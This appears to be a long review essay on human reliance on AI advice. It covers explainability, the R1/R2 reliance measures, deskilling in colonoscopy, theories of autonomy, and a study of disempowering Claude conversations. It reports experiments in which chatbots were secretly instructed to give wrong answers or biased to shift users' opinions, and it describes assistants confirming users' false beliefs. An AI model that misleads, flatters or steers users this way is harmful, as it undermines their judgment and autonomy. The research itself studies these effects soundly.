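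In one example, a dermatologist and an AI disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancer. He is inclined to overrule the AI but hesitates, because on average it is more accurate than doctors with his experience. He then looks at an image highlighting the pixels that mattered most to the AI's prediction and sees that they are far from the lesion. The explanation is useful because it leads him to rely less on the AI and follow his own judgment.

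The patient, rather than the doctor, has reason to be more trusting. Ferrario and Loi call the doctor and the AI together a "dyad" and argue that explanations can make the dyad more reliable even though the AI stays the same. This leads them to the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust AI completely. The two kinds of trust are compatible because the patient is trusting the dyad, while the doctor is trusting only the AI.

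Whether explanations improve the dyad is an empirical question, and the participants who misjudged beer reviews are evidence against assuming that they do. The dermatologist had two advantages over them. He knew about skin, and he could see the problem at a glance. Explanations of this sort are better at exposing errors than at confirming right answers. If the highlighted pixels had been on the lesion, he would have learned much less, because an AI can rely on the right part of the image and still be wrong.

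The patient also cannot tell whether her doctor looks at the explanations or clicks past them. Ferrario and Loi note that it is hard to collect data on how well a particular doctor performs with a particular AI, and that hospitals are unlikely to publish such data. They therefore suggest that patients can treat explainability as a proxy for reliability. Given the experiments, explainability is a weak proxy unless the hospital can show that its doctors use the explanations to catch errors.

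### Confidence and sources

Bansal and colleagues' results modestly support stating uncertainty, since a confidence figure did as well as an explanation and takes less time to read. But no one can check such a figure on a single case. If an assistant puts the chance that a claim is valid at 90 per cent and the claim turns out to be invalid, the figure may still have been sound. Of 200 claims given that figure, about 180 should be valid. If only 150 are, the assistant is overconfident, and caseworkers should know that claims it rates at 90 per cent are valid only 75 per cent of the time. Only the office, not the claimant, can keep that tally, so the office has to test the figures before it asks anyone to act on them.

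The claimant can check a cited regulation without any such tally. He does have to open it, because a genuine regulation may not contain what the assistant attributes to it. A long list of sources is not much better than a short one if all the sources draw on the same original. O'Neill similarly remarked that reading extra copies of a newspaper adds nothing to its credibility.

### Tested systems that nobody can explain

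Computational reliabilism allows people to rely on a system that nobody can explain. No one can follow every step of a large neural network, but doctors also prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Durán and Pozzi think the view has an advantage because its kinds of evidence are independent of one another and none requires a second program to explain the system.

Ferrario and Loi argue that it would be unjustified to regard an explainable model tested on limited data as more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. They also consider a patient who trusts an AI because its developers used explanations to find and fix its faults. They argue that the improved system still has to pass tests, and that once it has, the patient can rely on those test results without knowing how the developers found the faults.

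This seems right as long as the tests resemble actual use. Suppose a skin-cancer system has learned to look for the ruler that doctors often place beside suspicious lesions. It will do well on any set of photographs taken the same way, no matter how large the set is. An explanation that highlights the ruler would reveal the fault before the system reached a clinic that doesn't use rulers. A sufficiently varied test would reveal it too, but someone would first have to think of leaving out the rulers.

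A reliable system may also base its decisions on unacceptable grounds. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of 95 per cent. Even if that figure were correct, it would be unjust for a judge to send someone to prison because of the curve of their mouth. A defendant who knew only the accuracy rate could not object to the grounds, because he would not know what they were.

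Reliabilism is a good reply to people who want every system to be explainable, but it does not justify secrecy. A buyer who cannot inspect a system's inner workings depends even more on documentation of who tested it, on which cases, and with what results.

### What openness can cost

O'Neill worried that people under scrutiny would invent reasons to give the public. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that scrutiny can do greater harm by leading experts to stop acting on their real reasons and do only what outsiders can understand. Much of what experts know is, by definition, hard for non-experts to follow, so requiring them to justify everything to the public can prevent them from using the skills the public needs.

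Nguyen's main example is Charity Navigator, an organisation that for years ranked charities largely by how little they spent on running costs. Donors found the measure sensible, and Nguyen admits using it. Charities had to compete on this ranking even though a charity that spends too little on itself can't hire the specialists it needs. Nguyen also describes a campus support group for LGBTQ+ students that had to justify its budget to administrators, most of whom did not share the students' experience and did not see why the students needed a safe space.

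The argument is about people, so it applies most directly to the caseworker. If she must choose a reason from a menu whenever she departs from the score, she may stop acting on anything the menu omits. The argument applies less well to the software. A developer who has to provide simple explanations may choose a simpler and less accurate model, but tests can measure that loss, whereas what a charity or a philosophy department loses is hard to measure. Published figures about AI can still have the same effect as the charity ranking. If buyers compare products by a single accuracy figure, suppliers will work to improve that figure whether or not it reflects what buyers need.

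Transparency can also serve the organisation that practises it. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft, discusses Wang's worry that disclosing how an algorithm works may make behaviour that benefits its operators seem normal, and that this can amount to manipulation when the operators are much more powerful than the people affected. For example, a lender that explains how to improve a credit score also teaches its customers to live in ways that suit lenders.

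Nguyen thinks transparency inhibits skill but also exposes bias and corruption, and that its benefits outweigh its harms when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. He also distinguishes openness toward other experts from openness toward the general public, which he considers more intrusive. This distinction is useful for AI because an auditor who can run a supplier's system on cases she chooses does not need the supplier to reduce it to a slogan, and would not be satisfied with one.

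### Different readers, different information

The benefits office could act on all this without publishing much. In its letter, it could tell the claimant that staff used a risk score, list the facts that counted against him, such as the missing statements for April and May, and explain how to correct them. This is worth doing whether or not the law entitles him to an explanation. It would help him find an error in his own case, though it would give him almost no evidence of whether the score is any good.

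A caseworker with the file in front of her and perhaps ten minutes needs an explanation that points to a page she can check, and a confidence figure that her office has compared with past results. A paragraph of fluent reasoning may do her more harm than good, since it takes time to read and may persuade her without giving her anything to check.

Neither of them can judge the system as a whole. That takes documentation, access, and a skilled, independent tester. The claimant will have to trust that tester, so the letter should also name whoever tested the score and include their findings for people with irregular hours.

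## How over-reliance is measured and how common it is

Even a well-tested risk score will be wrong about some claimants. Whether those claimants get their money then depends on a caseworker noticing the mistake. The caseworker may miss it because people who work with automated systems tend to let a system's output replace their own search for evidence. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, such as refusing a claim because the system recommended it, even though the file clearly supports the claimant. It also leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a forged payslip because the system did not flag it. The sepsis alert that missed two thirds of the sepsis patients in Michigan would have caused errors of omission if doctors had assumed that patients without an alert were well.

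People also make the opposite mistake of relying on AI too little. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the distinction to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who called over-reliance "misuse" of automation and under-reliance "disuse". Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 AI incidents reported between 2015 and 2025, and found that those involving over-reliance increased as AI spread. But counting incidents cannot show which mistake is more common, because over-reliance is more likely to be reported. Lawyers who file a brief citing six court cases that a language model invented make the news, but a doctor who dismisses a correct alert seldom does.

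### Two measures of reliance

The obvious experiment is to give people some wrong advice and count how often they accept it. But the count will include people who would have made the same mistake without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide, then show them the advice, then let them decide again. They use only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both:

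- **R1** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **R2** is the share of cases in which the person keeps her answer, out of all cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues call R1 "relative AI reliance" and R2 "relative self-reliance". A low R1 indicates under-reliance and a low R2 indicates over-reliance. They exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because these cases don't show which of the two the person relied on. They also see an ethical reason for recording the person's first answer. A caseworker who could not have decided a claim correctly alone is in a different position from one who abandoned the right decision because of the AI's advice.

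Neither number measures good judgment by itself. A caseworker who always obeys the AI has an R1 of 1 and an R2 of 0, and one who always ignores it has the reverse. One who switches at random in 30 per cent of disagreements will have an R1 of about 0.3 and an R2 of about 0.7. R1 and R2 add up to 1 in all of these cases, and only a sum above 1 indicates that a caseworker can tell right advice from wrong.

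Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice may make R1 lower in the laboratory than in workplaces where people see the advice first. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many people who use AI at work see its recommendation before they have formed a view, and that people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. The method has still become standard. Of the 22 experiments that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, 20 used it. Thirteen reported a measure of over-reliance by name, but only eight reported one of under-reliance.

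### A hundred claims

Suppose a caseworker decides 100 claims whose right answers later become known. Alone, she would get 70 right. She gets advice from one of two systems, a weaker one that is right on 80 claims or a stronger one that is right on 96.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 68 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 28 |
| Only the caseworker right | 10 | 2 |
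| Both wrong | 10 | 2 |

Suppose her R1 is 0.8 and her R2 is 0.4. With the weaker system, she switches to the right answer on 16 of the 20 claims where only the AI is right, and keeps the right answer on 4 of the 10 where only she is right. Together they get 60 + 16 + 4 = 80 claims right. That is ten more than she would get alone, but the same number the office would get by always following the AI. If she could always tell which of them was right, the total would be 90.

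In general, she does better than the AI only if she corrects more of its mistakes than she introduces. With the weaker system, 10 × R2 must therefore be greater than 20 × (1 − R1). Her scores make both sides equal to 4, so she only matches the AI.

For her and the stronger system to do better together than the system does alone, 2 × R2 must be greater than 28 × (1 − R1). Even if she never gives up a right answer, so that R2 is 1, her R1 has to be above about 0.93. If she relies on the AI as she did before, they get 68 + 22.4 + 0.8 = 91.2 claims right on average, nearly five fewer than the AI alone. With perfect judgment they would get 98, only two more than the AI alone.

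Schoeffer and colleagues prove something similar for yes-or-no decisions in which people see the advice from the start. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong will on average do no better than the AI, however much of its advice she accepts. If the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, anyone who accepts 92 per cent of its advice or less can't beat it, because her overrides will introduce at least as many errors as they correct.

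As systems improve, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to keep a human judge. If a system is wrong on four claims in 100, a caseworker can correct at most four, however skilled she is. An office could still defend keeping her on grounds of accuracy if some errors matter much more than others. With the stronger system and her old habits, she corrects 0.8 wrong decisions and changes 5.6 correct ones to wrong, so each correction would have to be worth seven of her mistakes. This is possible if her corrections prevent evictions and her mistakes cause only short delays. Otherwise, the office needs a reason other than accuracy to keep her, such as her authority to settle questions that the rules leave open.

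### Experiments with planted errors

R1 and R2 describe reliance but do not predict it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people to see what happens when an assistant's answers are sometimes wrong. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten.

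In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 80 per cent of the time. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not. Having the chatbot raised confidence from 65 to 77 on a scale of 100, although about half its answers were wrong.

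Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. The figure of 80 per cent overstates the chatbot's harm, because the planted answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. It is also hard to know how much scrutiny an answer received, since some participants may have thought the question over and found the chatbot's justification convincing.

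The same figures imply that people with the chatbot would outscore those without it as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time, if people behaved the same way whatever its error rate. In the experiment it was right about half the time, and access to it raised average accuracy by roughly five points.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. On a question answered without the chatbot, time pressure reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Participants under time pressure who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent of answers right when it was accurate, but only 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. A caseworker with a long queue may therefore benefit most from accurate advice but also be the most easily misled when the advice is wrong.

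In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group, and followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. They also did much better without the chatbot, getting 64.2 per cent right, but its wrong answers still lowered their score to 45.5 per cent. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear which helped.

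### Giving up "I don't know"

The caseworker can pay, refuse or ask for more evidence. Most experiments on reliance give participants no option comparable to the third. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline to answer. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose them because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

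In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent of the time. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. When nothing was at stake, people with AI were right 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. People with AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some of them must have abandoned right answers that they would have reached alone.

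In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Where people could choose whether to ask the AI, those playing for money asked it less often and gave more right answers with AI than those with nothing at stake. In the final experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the share of right answers with AI was 14 per cent with money at stake and 7 per cent without. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined to answer only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for people without AI.

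A reasonable person might have behaved in much the same way. When a right answer adds as much to the score as a wrong one takes away, it makes sense to answer if the chance of being right is above one half. Someone who has found AI reliable on other subjects could easily suppose that it is right more than half the time about films. She would be mistaken, but nothing in the wording of the AI's answers would have warned her. Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure how accurate participants believed the AI was. They list trust in it as one possible explanation, along with the ease of using an answer that is already there.

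### What planted errors can show about current systems

When advice is nearly always right, following it is sensible, and an experiment would need thousands of cases to observe how people respond to the exceptions. Experimenters therefore plant errors. Their results show that wrong advice causes people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, which also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Shaw and Nave had to instruct their chatbot to give wrong answers. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three missed the hardest one but were often right on the others.

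The share of decisions that wrong advice spoils equals the share in which only the person would have been right, multiplied by 1 − R2. For the caseworker with an R2 of 0.4, that is 6 claims in 100 with the weaker system and 1.2 in 100 with the stronger one. She over-relies to the same degree on both systems, but this harms far fewer claimants when she uses the stronger one.

But her R2 may not stay at 0.4. As errors become rarer, people may stop looking for them, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI were less careful in reading CVs and made worse choices than those with a deliberately imperfect one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. They might do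 so even more readily, but it would then do them much less harm.

Professional training does not remove the problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a study by Dratsch and others of radiologists reading mammograms. Their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI made wrong suggestions. Experience made the drop smaller but did not prevent it. The researchers planted these errors too, so the figures describe how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, and a hospital would still need to know how many its own system makes.

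### People who ignore good advice

In the experiment that introduced R1 and R2, people mostly ignored the AI. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI classified 86 per cent of reviews correctly, but each participant saw 16 reviews chosen so that the AI was right on half. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, R1 was 30 per cent, meaning that when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 70 per cent of the time. R2 was 72 per cent.

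People switched to the AI's answer in 30 per cent of disagreements when it was right and in 28 per cent when it was wrong, which is barely better than switching at random. These figures suggest that people could hardly recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues read the high R2 as a sign that they could. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised R1 to 39 per cent and left R2 almost unchanged at 69 per cent. This suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong, though the rise in R1 was only just statistically significant.

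Set beside Shaw and Nave's chatbot, the hotel reviews show how much the answer to "how common is over-reliance?" depends on the experiment:

| Experiment | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, verdict only | 28% | 70% |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with highlighted words | 31% | 61% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 80% | 7% |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no payment or feedback | 80% | 12% |
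| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, payment and feedback | 58% | 8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Schemmer and colleagues counted only cases in which the person had first given the opposite answer. The difference between the experiments is still large, and their designs probably explain much of it. People judging hotel reviews had already given an answer when they received a one-line verdict they had not asked for, whereas people using the chatbot had chosen to consult it, usually before writing down an answer, and it gave them reasons. A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), falls in between. Its participants followed wrong advice about three times in five, overriding it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

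Ibrahim and colleagues mention several causes of under-reliance: overconfidence, discomfort with automation, and distrust that lingers after a machine has made a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this distrust "algorithm aversion" in 2015. People also discount advice from other people. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's.

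A claimant can lose his home if a caseworker follows the system's wrong recommendation to refuse payment, or if she rejects a correct recommendation to pay because she dislikes being told what to do by software. He is less likely to discover the second mistake, because he will read in the letter that a member of staff decided his claim. An office that investigates only the cases in which staff followed the system will never find out how often they were wrong to overrule it.

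### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, nearly all from before chatbots were common. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

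The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both on fake hotel reviews and on pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the pair 69 per cent. On the birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation, based on the hundred claims, may also contribute: a more capable person can correct more of the AI's errors.

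When the AI is more accurate than the person, such results point to under-reliance, though readers often take them as proof of over-reliance. In a yes-or-no task, a pair that always followed the AI would match the AI's score. The pair can score lower only if the person rejects right advice more often than wrong advice. In the hotel experiment, people must have rejected right advice at least four more times per 100 reviews than they rejected wrong advice. They probably also accepted plenty of wrong advice, but that alone could not have lowered the pair's score below the AI's.

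The same team has since published a successor that covers generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The second comparison also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. But the pattern matches the one the team found by hand two years earlier.

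In the new analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers, a result that was absent in 2024. That larger gain may not reflect better judgment, because when the AI is better than the person at the task, as in the earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised, people's scores rise if they simply agree with it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied correctly by two to four percentage points, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

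*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the 2024 analysis reached its pessimistic conclusion because it took too little account of human learning. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives this some support, since participants became more selective about when to rely on the AI when they were paid for correct answers and told after each question whether they had been right. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

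### When deferring is rational

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe outcomes, and neither is always a fault. A caseworker who always follows the stronger system will accept wrong advice on four claims in 100, and each of those counts as over-reliance. If she cannot tell which four are wrong, she cannot do better. Schemmer and colleagues accept this reasoning when the AI's errors follow no detectable pattern. To maximize accuracy, people should then always follow an AI that is better than they are on average and never follow one that is worse. Shaw and Nave likewise say that surrendering to a statistically superior system may be the best choice.

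The calculation changes when she has evidence about the particular case. She and the weaker system disagree on 30 claims where one of them is right, and the AI is right on 20 of those. The odds are 2 to 1 in its favour, so she should overrule it only on evidence that is more than twice as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. With the stronger system, the odds are 28 to 2, so the evidence has to be more than 14 times as likely. This is equivalent to the earlier condition, since 2 × R2 is greater than 28 × (1 − R1) exactly when R2 is more than 14 times (1 − R1).

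A hunch that the claimant seems honest will rarely meet that standard, because dishonest claimants often seem honest too. A bank statement for May meets it if the system recommended refusal because that statement was missing. The surgeon's observation that her patient has looked grey since breakfast falls somewhere in between. She would need to know roughly how many patients look grey and still recover well at home.

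All this assumes that she knows how accurate the system is on claims like this one, such as those from people with irregular hours, and not just across the whole office. Without any figures, she has little reason to defer to the system and not much more reason to refuse. The film questions show what can happen when people rely on their general impression of AI instead.

Some questions have no correct answer against which to score her. Whether a man had a "good reason" for losing his bank statements depends partly on how much the office is willing to forgive. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same point about people who ask language models about relationships, careers or what is right. Deference is harder to detect there because no later event proves the advice wrong, and R1 and R2 cannot be calculated. An AI's greater accuracy also can't be a reason to defer to it on a question where accuracy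 has no clear meaning.

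## What self-determination requires and how AI advice can erode it

Many questions people ask AI assistants about their private lives have no correct answer. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city, where she would see much less of her elderly mother. Even if everything the assistant tells her about pay, rents and train times is true, its advice could leave her with less control over her own life. Philosophers would disagree about how, because they disagree about what self-determination is.

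### What an accurate adviser can damage

According to one family of views, people govern themselves when they act on motives they endorse on reflection. Harry Frankfurt's example, from 1971, was a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants to be rid of that desire. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he would rather not have, so he does not act of his own free will. Gerald Dworkin similarly understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and values and to accept them or try to change them. He also required that the reflection itself be free of manipulation and deception. Without that condition, people would count as autonomous even if a propagandist had instilled their desires and values and then gotten them to approve of them.

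The assistant could interfere with endorsement without saying anything false. If every answer compares the two cities by income, the woman may come to care more about income and less about her mother. She would then sincerely endorse the move, but whether she had decided for herself would depend on how she came to endorse it.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person also needs an adequate range of options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can choose when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing more important, so he is not autonomous, even if he is content. An adviser that offers three sensible suggestions leaves a person's other options open. The woman can still ask her present employer for a raise even if the assistant never mentions it. But accurate advice can remove options when many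 people follow it. If an assistant correctly tells every family in a village that the school in town is better, and they all move their children, the village school will close.

On Raz's account, as on most others, self-determination also requires certain mental abilities. The woman has to be able to imagine living in the other city, foresee what she would regret, and stick to a plan. Good advice can weaken these abilities because she no longer has to use them.

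Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's choices. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. The company behind the assistant could likewise start favouring employers who pay it, even if its advice to the woman is accurate today. A newspaper editor has a similar power over readers, but few would call them dominated, because they can buy another paper and the editor answers to the courts. How far the company dominates the woman therefore depends on how easily she could stop using the assistant and whether anyone can hold the company to account.

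### Competence and values in one domain

Most of the available evidence concerns competence and endorsement. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) build their account on these two conditions and apply it to people who decide with an AI system's help. They consider one domain at a time, because a doctor could lose autonomy in reading scans and keep it everywhere else. They do not think every such loss is bad, since a programmer who has become worse at coding alone may achieve more with an assistant than she did without one. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and control over their own values.

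Buijsman and colleagues argue first that competence suffers because AI systems rarely show signs of failing. Following Martin Heidegger, they observe that people using a good tool attend to their work and notice the tool only when it breaks. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong. A radiologist can see that a patient in an MRI scanner has stopped holding his breath, and can pause the scan. But an AI system's wrong answers usually look like its right ones, and tiny changes to an image can make it give an absurd answer with high confidence. Users therefore don't know when to stop and think. Buijsman and colleagues count metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, as part of competence. Someone who feels sure for no good reason cannot tell whether her decisions are bringing her closer to what she wants.

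This seems to explain why people follow wrong advice so often, but it applies to human advisers too. A confident financial adviser may also give no sign of being wrong. AI and human advisers differ in degree here, and better warnings could reduce the difference.

Competence can also decline over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study by Wessel in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on decision support, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Other people may never acquire the skill. In an experiment by Darvishi and others, students gave better feedback on classmates' work when an AI tool prompted them. Once the researchers removed the tool, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. The experiment was too short to show a lasting loss, and the professionals in Wessel's study were judging themselves.

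The argument about values concerns how a person came to hold them, as does Dworkin's condition on reflection. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the change fits her deepest commitments. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had biased towards one side. Both the participants' posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the model's side noticed the bias, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not agree.

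Buijsman and colleagues infer from such results that repeated use could gradually change people's values without their knowledge. This goes well beyond the evidence. The results concern opinions about social media rather than deep commitments, and nobody followed the participants for years. The participants' failure to notice the bias also doesn't show that they were unable to notice it. Most people absorb values from parents and friends without noticing, and few would call all of those values inauthentic. AI may be more worrying because a few companies' models reach so many people. Buijsman and colleagues note that these models tend to reflect American norms, so users elsewhere may be at greater risk.

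### Colonoscopy without the AI

Medicine offers better evidence about skill, because doctors' performance is easier to measure than a manager's or a friend's. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some commercial AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether an examination used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

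The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), but these were too rare for a modest fall to be detectable.

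Several other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra colonoscopies mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not rule out other differences between the two periods. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to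 normal after an unusually good spell.

In examinations done with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before the system arrived. Perhaps the AI made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or perhaps something else lowered detection that winter, both with and without AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls the result a "signal" that needs further testing. Budzyń and colleagues, in a published reply to their critics, likewise described their work as hypothesis-generating.

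A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
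|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and only while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI was used.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish study also counted adenomas of every size, and its doctors may have missed mainly small ones that the Norwegian measure left out. The Norwegian trial was also too imprecise to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the rate after AI runs from about 23 to 31 per cent, and the low end would be a fall almost as large as the Polish one.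 Among the less experienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some decline.

Detection rates may not be the best measure of what matters to patients either. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), discusses a Japanese study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline over three years. The letter points out that doctors there found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI as with it, and suggests that the system draws attention to trivial growths. The comparison was observational, so the patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. If the suggestion is right, the AI changed what the doctors looked for without reducing their detection skills.

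People can lose some unaided skill without losing autonomy. In another letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does well and give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. A doctor who can no longer find polyps alone will have trouble noticing when the system misses one, so losing that skill also reduces her control.

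### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Good judgment about a job or a marriage can't be measured by a detection rate, so *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which people seemed to be giving that judgment up. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

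They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgments are not really hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Because a conversation seldom reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for each:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant may give the user a false picture of the world, for instance by confirming that her colleagues are conspiring against her.
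- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant, for instance by asking whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the assistant, for instance by sending the break-up message it wrote.

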